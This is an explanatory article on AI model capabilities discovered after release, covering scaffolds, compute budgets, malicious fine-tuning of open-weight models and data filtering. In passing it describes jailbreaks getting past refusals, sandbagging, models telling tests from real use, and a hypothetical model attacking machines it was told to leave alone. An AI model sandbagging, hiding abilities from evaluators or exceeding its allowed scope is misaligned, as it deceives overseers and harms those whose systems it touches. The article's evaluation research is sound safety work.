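# Dangerous capabilities discovered after an AI model's public release

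## What it means to find a dangerous capability after release

A dangerous capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that could lead to severe harm, either through misuse or because humans lose control of the model. The standard examples are helping people without expertise to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and evading oversight. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, took a similar definition from a 2023 presidential order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought such definitions were too vague.

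Developers of leading models test for dangerous capabilities before release and publish some of the results, but the tests can miss things. After release, an outside researcher, a user or the developer itself sometimes shows that a model can do more than the developer had reported. Such evidence is a capability finding. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls this the unexpected capabilities problem. It cites the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that some of a model's abilities come to light only once a million people have used it. Testing has since become harder. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

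An unsettled question in AI regulation is whether anyone who finds a dangerous capability in a released model, or anyone else, should have to report it to a public authority as an incident when nobody has yet come to harm. Answering it requires defining some terms first.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts step by step. Most people use models only through a system, which combines one or more models with other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

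The scaffold is the part of that surrounding software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold passes sums to a calculator. An elaborate one lets the model plan a task, run programs, read the results and try again, and people usually call the model and scaffold together an agent. Changing the scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters, but fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, by its developer or someone else, often on a modest set of examples. Some companies let customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's own computers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, run them and retrain them without needing permission.

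Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model to show the most it can do at a task. The same model can score very differently when a tester asks a question once in plain words (weak elicitation) than when the tester rewrites the question many times, supplies tools and allows a thousand attempts (strong elicitation). Developers report their tests and safeguards in a system card, which they publish with the model. Some of those tests measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine. A correct answer to a dangerous question can give little uplift if it is easy to find elsewhere.

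Three more terms come from the study of accidents. An incident is an event involving an AI system that led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when two aircraft pass too close to each other. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Usage varies somewhat. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" only for a condition of the system.

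### How findings come about, and whether the ability was there all along

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangers in released models, attributes risk after release to problems that testers missed and problems that later improvements add. It can be hard to tell which kind a particular finding is, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to a great many sequences of words, including ones it will never produce in practice. In the strict sense, then, nearly every capability was already present at release.

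Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a more usable standard. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. A method elicits a capability if it makes behaviors inside this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. Because the set depends on the budget, so does whether the model already had the capability. The concept is more a way of thinking than a way to measure, and they acknowledge that it has no unique estimator, but it helps with each of the ways people find a capability.

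One way a dangerous capability can appear after release is through a new scaffold or a larger computing budget. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. Even a prompt that tells a language model to reason step by step can raise its performance markedly, and users discovered this on models that had already been released. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company changes only its rate limit, letting customers send more requests per hour. Agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into each hour then become usable.

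Suppose that a model succeeds at a hard task once in 1,000 independent attempts. A tester who runs ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success, while someone who runs 5,000 has a better than 99% chance. The failures hardly matter if success is easy to recognize, as it is when a piece of software either opens a locked system or fails to. In this example, the model had the ability at release, but the tester made too few attempts to see it. According to Li and Liu, a scaffold that saves partial progress or fetches outside information can instead carry a model through a chain of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling would almost never complete. The model's parameters have not changed, but with its tools it can do something that it could not do alone.

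Retraining is the route where the answer is least clear from the outside. Li and Liu give a formula for one common method, which rewards good answers while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier self. For two possible answers *a* and *b*,

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of an answer before retraining, $q$ its probability afterwards, $R$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If *a* starts out 10,000 times rarer than *b*, the first term on the right is about −9.2. Once the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, passes 9.2, *a* becomes the more common answer. Someone who compares test scores before and after sees an ability appear from nowhere, although the retraining has only made a rare answer frequent. A leap in scores is therefore weak evidence that retraining created anything. The better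 check is to go back to the original model with a much larger number of attempts and see whether the behavior turns up.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use information theory to address the same difficulty. Before fine-tuning, a model can score the same whether an ability is dormant or absent. The difference matters for safety because someone with little money and data may be able to bring out a dormant ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information and is easier to foresee. The paper proposes measuring, in bits, how much predictive information fine-tuning moved from the training data into the model's parameters. The measure adds up the model's prediction errors on each training example when it first sees it, then subtracts the errors the fine-tuned model would make on the same number of new examples.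 The paper proves properties of the measure and works through toy models. The measure also requires the record of a completed training run, so a developer cannot use it to identify a model's dormant abilities before release if nobody has yet tried the fine-tuning.

Some dangerous capabilities are found without new software or retraining, when a user tries something nobody had tried before. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model exhaustively, because there are so many tasks it might turn out to be good at. If the new use involves no new tools, the model already had the ability at release. The same is true when someone runs a better test on an unchanged model, with more careful prompts or more attempts than the developer allowed. The earlier test may also have understated the model's ability because models sometimes perform below their ability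 during evaluations, a behavior known as sandbagging. In all these cases, the discovery reveals a danger that already existed, and some users may have known about it earlier without saying so.

Whether an ability was dormant at release or came later matters a good deal when judging the developer, who could have found a dormant ability by testing harder but perhaps could not have foreseen a later one. It makes little difference to someone who has to defend a hospital network or a water supply.

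### Safeguard failures, disobedient models and misuse

Suppose a company releases a model and states in its system card that the model cannot break into a well-defended computer network unaided. Months later, a researcher connects the model to a scaffold that keeps notes and retries failed steps. The researcher makes a capability finding when the model then breaks into a practice network they built for the test.

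A company may train its model to refuse requests to attack networks, only for a user to find a prompt that gets past the refusal. This jailbreak is a failure of a safeguard, and by itself it doesn't show how good the model is at attacking. If the model's attack is as clumsy as the company's system card reported, the user has not discovered a dangerous capability. Jailbreaks and capability findings often occur together, because a researcher may have to get around the refusal before measuring anything. Anderljung and colleagues treat safeguard failures as a separate "deployment safety problem", but they also point out that undiscovered capabilities make this problem worse, because a developer has to guard against abilities it does not know about.

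A customer might tell the model to probe one server and leave the rest of the network alone, and the model might attack the neighboring machines as well. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. The new finding here is the propensity, since the company may have already reported exactly how well the model attacks servers but did not expect it to attack these ones. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that worrying propensities may deserve reporting too, even though they are not capabilities.

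Finally, a criminal uses the model to enter a hospital's network and lock its patient records. This is completed misuse with a date, a victim and a loss, so an ordinary incident report suits it. The crime is also a capability finding if the system card had reported that the model could not do this, but if the card had already reported the ability, the crime adds nothing to what was known about the model's abilities.

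Writers on the subject conflate newly discovered capabilities with other problems found after release. A commentary in Tech Policy Press (2024) lists jailbreaks, deceptive behavior and new capabilities that users drew out of released models, calls all of them incidents, and concludes that tests before release may greatly underestimate what models can do. Only the new capabilities support that conclusion. A jailbreak is evidence of weak safeguards rather than of capabilities that the tests missed.

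### Why report it when nothing has happened

The researcher in the example has harmed nobody. The practice network held nothing of value, so the break-in was hardly even a near miss, and a form with fields for the date of the event, the people affected and the extent of the damage would be mostly blank. But the researcher has learned what the model could do to someone else's network.

The argument for reporting a dangerous capability is that knowing about it is most useful before anyone has used it to cause harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that finders report to a central coordinator, which passes the important cases to "defenders" in government and industry before the public hears of them. Agencies could then repair weak points in infrastructure, and other developers could check whether their own models have the same capability. The model's developer could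 block certain users, limit the rate of requests, switch off features or withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing these steps in advance. Developers largely can't enforce them for an open-weight model, because other people already have copies on their own machines, but a report could still warn those who would have to defend against it.

However, capability findings fit awkwardly with the purposes of incident reports. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes, learning how to prevent future harm and holding someone responsible for past harm, and they found that few reporting systems in other industries serve both. A capability finding can serve only the first, because it involves no past harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* itself warns that if definitions are vague, companies that fear liability may flood the authority with trivial reports, and companies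 unsure of legal protection may send none.

The word "unexpected" also causes difficulty, because a finding is unexpected only relative to a baseline, the developer's dated record from before release of what the model could and could not do and how the developer tested it. If the system card in the example had reported fifty failed attempts on a specified kind of network, with specified tools and a specified computing budget, the researcher's result would plainly be unexpected. If the card had only called the risk from cyberattacks acceptable, the result would not contradict it, and the company could reply that it had known all along. Real records are often about as vague as the second card. Several companies released models in 2025 after tests that, according to Bengio and colleagues, could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. It is hard to say what later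 discovery would be unexpected after a statement like that. A law that required developers to report unexpected capabilities would need a trigger for that duty, and without a baseline nobody could establish whether the trigger had occurred.

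## Experiments that change the tools, prompts or computing budget around a fixed model

The cleanest way to measure how much the prompt, tools, memory or computing budget affects a model's performance is to change one or more of them, keep the model's parameters fixed and run the same tasks again. If the scores change by more than chance would explain, those changes are the cause. These experiments show how much a released model's results can differ from those its developer published, even without retraining. The difference varies greatly between kinds of task.

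### Early estimates of the gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training. The techniques help with different tasks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test has no obvious equivalent on a reading test. The paper therefore converts each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

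The calculation has four steps. Take a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ and measure its performance on some task. Add the enhancement and measure again. Then estimate $C'$, the amount of training computing at which a model without the enhancement would reach the second score. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged. The user puts a few worked solutions into the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google had trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 8.7 times as much computing to train. On two sets of mathematical word problems, adding chain of thought to the smaller version raised its score more than switching to the larger version did. Davidson and colleagues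 estimated that the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much computing in training. Each answer took up to ten times as much computing to produce.

Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. These numbers are rough, partly because they come from papers by other researchers, who may have picked tests that favored their own technique. The larger PaLM was also undertrained for its size, which inflates the estimate for chain of thought, and data from newer models gave smaller gains. Several of the highest figures also involve fine-tuning, so they are not evidence about a fixed model. The unit doesn't make sense for many agents, because a language model without tools can't browse the web or run a program however long its developer trains it.

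METR (2024), a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple website. OpenAI's further training of the model had raised a basic agent's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then held the model fixed and improved the scaffold. In the most elaborate version, the agent had more tools and proposed eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, picked one. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, although it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so tests that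 use a poor scaffold can easily underestimate a model's abilities.

METR's agents could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, and their success rate had levelled off by that limit. In 2026, some evaluators allowed at least 100 times as many tokens, and the best models were still improving at the higher limit.

### Letting a model remember its own reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at them, and the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the scaffold. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once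 the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of dropping it, a technique called compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

The organization that runs the test, ARC Prize, later made a similar comparison. This is stronger evidence than a company's own comparison, because a company has an interest in showing that its model is better than a public test suggests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's next flagship model did under two scaffolds, or harnesses, in September 2026. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compacted long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7%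 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

Those two scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but the gap exists at every setting. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other at the maximum setting, and 35.2% and 96.7% at "none". The better harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for the best run against $26,000.

Press coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored earlier. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Changing the model within the same harness accounts for about 55 points of the gap, and changing the harness around the same model accounts for the other 37. Treating the whole gap as progress between models would overstate that progress by about two thirds.

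### Larger computing budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated cyberattacks. Some of its tasks are short exercises in which the agent must exploit a weakness to find hidden text, called a flag. Others take place on cyber ranges, practice networks where the agent must complete a long series of steps. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

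The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a little over four and a half doublings, at between five and six points each. An ordinary person could afford the larger budget. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Such testing is expensive because it has to be repeated over many tasks.

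A later and broader experiment supports the finding. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity. They used one simple scaffold for the main comparison and computing budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. They allowed repeated submissions and compacted the history when it grew long. They avoided scaffolds tailored to particular tests to find out what anyone could get with simple methods. Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, and newer models usually did better at the large budgets than older ones.

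The cyber tests in AISI's *More compute, more capability* included The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated time horizons, meaning how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls below 80%. On the shorter cyber exercises, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

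Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI nevertheless kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because, without it, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The resulting figures are useful for comparing models, but they understate what any of the models can do.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the reasoning. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the cost of each solution is public. The other four models solved none.

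Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, which solved three more problems, for a total of five. The cheapest successful attempts on these three cost $363, $405 and $617, but other attempts at the same problems failed, so a single attempt at each with a $700 limit could easily have missed all three. Reaching five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each.

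This is weaker evidence about budgets than the AISI work, because Epoch AI also varied the agent's set-up and tried some problems more often than others. The results don't show how much of the rise from two to five came from spending more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. That count includes solutions from outside Epoch AI, some from a large batch of proofs that OpenAI released, so it doesn't measure what Astra could have done with a larger budget.

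### Why the gains differ by task

Extra computing helps most when an agent can tell whether it has succeeded, because it can then discard failed attempts and keep trying. This loop can be very simple. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) notes that early systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by keeping a set of candidate solutions, expanding them and occasionally discarding those that failed a check.

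Medical advice provides no such signal. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against doctors' criteria, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related limit in ten models. Running many attempts in parallel helped less than it could have because the models were poor at choosing the right answer from those they had produced. Longer single runs also plateaued, but the study did not use compaction, as AISI did, so some of the plateau may be due to the models' context windows filling up.

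*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four sets of tasks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving as its budget grew, but at the largest budgets each doubling improved results less than the one before. The straight-line trend that AISI saw in its cyber tests therefore probably won't continue indefinitely.

The benefit of a tool depends even more on the task. A calculator helps with arithmetic, but in one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, access to a translation program did not noticeably improve translation. The effect also depends on the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed data on 18 models from a public leaderboard and found that on one test, switching to a specialized scaffold made some models more accurate and others less accurate. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at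 about a hundredth of the cost. Such a saving could matter as much as a higher score to someone who wants to misuse a model.

### Whether newer models still need elaborate scaffolds

If scaffolds mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, they should add less as models improve. Some results fit this, including published scores on software-engineering tasks compared in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models, and scores have less room to spread out near the top of a scale.

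METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is a more direct test. Claude Code and Codex are the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, and many people expected them to outperform METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each product beat those scaffolds. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, about what chance would produce, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR cautions that both products are built to work with a human user, whereas its tests run them without one, and that its adaptations of them were somewhat rough.

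*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and reading files. Before starting, Starace recorded a prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On the harder questions, however, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold. Changing the scaffold shifted one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace is a single independent researcher and five models is a small sample, but recording the prediction first makes the result harder to dismiss.

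These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "scaffold" covers several things. A new model may gain little from a detailed plan that someone else wrote for it, but it can still do much worse when its scaffold erases its memory or stops it early. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models make better use of a large budget. Models may also do part of the scaffold-builder's work themselves. When ARC Prize gave Astra somewhere to run code, it wrote its own search programs and planners for each game. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a shift in this direction as plausible, but reports that control procedures specific to ARC-AGI-3 still helped GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's result is therefore good evidence that a polished commercial scaffold adds little on long programming tasks, but it doesn't establish that a recent model has shown everything it can do.

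### Which gains a developer could have foreseen

Anyone testing a model before release can give it more tokens and more attempts. A developer may decide that the largest budgets cost too much, but a success rate that is still rising when the test stops is a clear warning that users who spend more will achieve more. The developer can therefore foresee such gains, though not their exact size.

OpenAI already used both memory settings from the ARC-AGI-3 case in ChatGPT and Codex, and had trained its models to work with them. The low scores surprised people because an outside tester had used a generic scaffold. Outsiders don't automatically get more out of a model than its developer does, and the survey of scaffolds found that companies' own reported scores consistently beat the best results from open-source scaffolds. An outsider's result is therefore most informative when it beats what the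 developer achieved with its own preferred tools.

Other gains depend on tools that may not exist on release day. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, whose parameters stayed fixed. The small model's average accuracy on four tests rose from 0.488 to 0.763, and on each test it scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 did without a scaffold. The method worked best where the stronger model could turn the reasoning into a fixed procedure, which suggests that some of the new ability lies in the scaffold. If the stronger model comes out a year after the weaker one, nobody can run this experiment when the weaker one is released. The developer could have predicted at that point that scaffolds would improve, but would have struggled to predict which tasks they would make possible.

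There has been little progress in forecasting such gains. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to project them in compute-equivalent terms and warned that their draft contained a lot of guesswork. Davidson and colleagues instead recommend a safety buffer, where the developer applies protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one it considers dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts. With a buffer, the developer doesn't need to know what the next tool will be, but still has to guess how large to make the buffer.

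### From a higher score to a real danger

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, as AISI says of any evaluation that stops while performance is still rising. But the bound applies to a particular set-up, and it can overstate what real users could achieve if that set-up gives help they would lack. McFadyen and colleagues tested one condition in which the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct and let it try again up to 999 times. This is realistic for an attack on a server but much less so for a question about chemistry or medicine, because a user who could check every answer would have little need for the model's help.

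The targets in these experiments can also be artificial. AISI tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on its cyber ranges with up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. It added that its ranges are easier targets than real networks, partly because they lack some security features. ARC-AGI-3 is further from real harm, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra's 37-point gain there is excellent evidence that a scaffold can matter, but it doesn't show how much the same harness would add to a cyberattack, and none of these experiments measures uplift.

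The most useful result of this research for judging whether a capability is unexpected is the curve of success rate against budget. If a developer reports only that a model failed a cyber range, an outsider who uses ten times as many tokens may get the model to succeed without learning anything the developer couldn't easily have predicted. If the developer instead reports the success rate at several budgets with a specified scaffold, a later success further along the same curve is expected, but one far above the curve at a budget the developer had already tried is unexpected.

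## Experiments that retrain a released model

Anyone with suitable computers can retrain an open-weight model, so tests of the released version cover only one of the versions people will use. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's first open-weight model, as released, declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. A copy retrained to comply could refuse almost none.

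To find out how dangerous an outsider could make a model, researchers can train a copy to be as dangerous as they can make it and measure the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating such worst-case tests as a necessary step before an open release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it tried to make a near-final version of the larger one dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model of this quality but not build one from scratch.

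The researchers produced a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it further to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

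The model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and beat o3 by one point on the other. Human experts remained better than the model at debugging protocols. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

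Retraining barely improved the models' cybersecurity skills. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the practice networks unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The models tested were from mid-2025. Some newer models can finish AISI's 32-step practice attack, so the same training could have a larger effect on a newer open-weight model.

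Wallace and colleagues report that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They argued largely from marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already obtain. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison and so somewhat strengthens the conclusion that its marginal risk is small. But they also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

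The study probably didn't find the worst case. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody restored the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study is still a much better baseline than a test of the released version alone, because it records what a well-funded attacker achieved with stated methods.

Other developers have tested less. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested an open model from Meta on biological and chemical knowledge and experimental design, and concluded from the results that release was unlikely to add to catastrophic risk. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

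### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent retraining from bringing out dangerous capabilities by removing the relevant material from the data before training begins. OpenAI did this to a limited extent with gpt-oss, which it trained on about half as much biology-related data as its o4-mini model. The reduction had no clear effect on the biology scores.

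O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on a set filtered to remove texts containing terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the hazardous topics than those trained on the full set, and did about as well on unrelated subjects.

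The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters). Safeguards that developers add after the initial training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the relevant passage, because the models could use it. However, someone who has already found the passage may not gain much from the model.

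The 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a genuinely hazardous dataset might require rarer expertise.

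### Putting viruses back into Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learns patterns in DNA the way a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. In 2025, two research groups tested whether fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version could restore the missing abilities.

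*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) retrained the model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became much better at predicting those genomes. On 12 viral genomes left out of the retraining, it did slightly better than a control version trained on viruses that infect bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also became somewhat able to predict which mutations help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, although its training data had not included that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.59, while a specialized tool scored 0.8. The retraining restored some predictive ability, but an attacker would do better at this task with the specialized tool.

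Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how far such training carries over to related viruses. When they held back one species and trained the model on its close relatives, it took less than an hour on one chip for the model to predict the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. The training carried over much less when they held back a whole genus, the next level of classification up. The model's measure of error fell by about 20% in one family of viruses and did not fall significantly in another. Training for about 29 chip-hours also raised the correlation between the model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but close to the result of an older model trained on unfiltered data.

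Wei and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict mutation effects from Evo 2's internal activity, without changing Evo 2's parameters. Its predictions were about as good as those of the unfiltered model. Evo 2 therefore still contained some useful information about viruses despite the filter, even though its ordinary outputs did not show it.

### The 2026 experiments on protein models

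Neither Evo 2 study could compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so neither could measure how much ability the filter had removed. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model, using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some versions on all the data and others on data that excluded either all viral proteins or those from certain groups of viruses.

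The filter worked as intended at first, and it worked better on larger models. One test measured how well a model could rank the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, scores rose by 0.196 on a correlation scale without the filter, but by only 0.071 with it. On proteins from other organisms, the filtered models improved with size almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

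The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. Average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered models at every size, though performance on non-viral proteins fell slightly. In the most expensive case, recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip, or $47 to $79 at the prices they assumed. The retraining used less than 0.5% as much data as the original training.

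Larger models needed more data to relearn, contrary to what Maiwald and colleagues had expected. They improved faster with each step, but the filter had also put them further behind. At the same prices, recovery on one of the tests cost roughly $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $15 for one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for the largest. If that trend continued, the cost could become a real obstacle for much bigger models. The trend is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, and because an earlier study of language models found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover.

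The team also fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on the viral mutation test rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap between it and the unfiltered model. On another set of viral tests, with proteins unlike those in the fine-tuning data, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. Fine-tuning without viral data could therefore restore some of the lost ability, but full recovery required the proteins that had been filtered out.

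These scores measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how they relate to the ability to cause harm. The prices also exclude the work of finding and preparing data. That omission matters little for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but more for the language models in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker could undo that filter for less than $100 if a suitable dataset already exists. They treat 10,000 steps as enough for recovery, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues describe their models as still resistant up to that point. Even if recovery took ten times as long, the computing would cost less than $1,000.

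### Dormant abilities, new knowledge and new models

*Deep Ignorance* includes a good test of whether an ability that appears after fine-tuning was dormant. The researchers suppressed models' biological knowledge after the initial training, then retrained the models on general encyclopedia text. The suppressed knowledge soon returned, even though they had not chosen the text to teach it. The same text did not give this knowledge to models that had never seen the documents filtered out of their training data. Much of gpt-oss's improvement on biology also reflected dormant ability, since it came from ending refusals.

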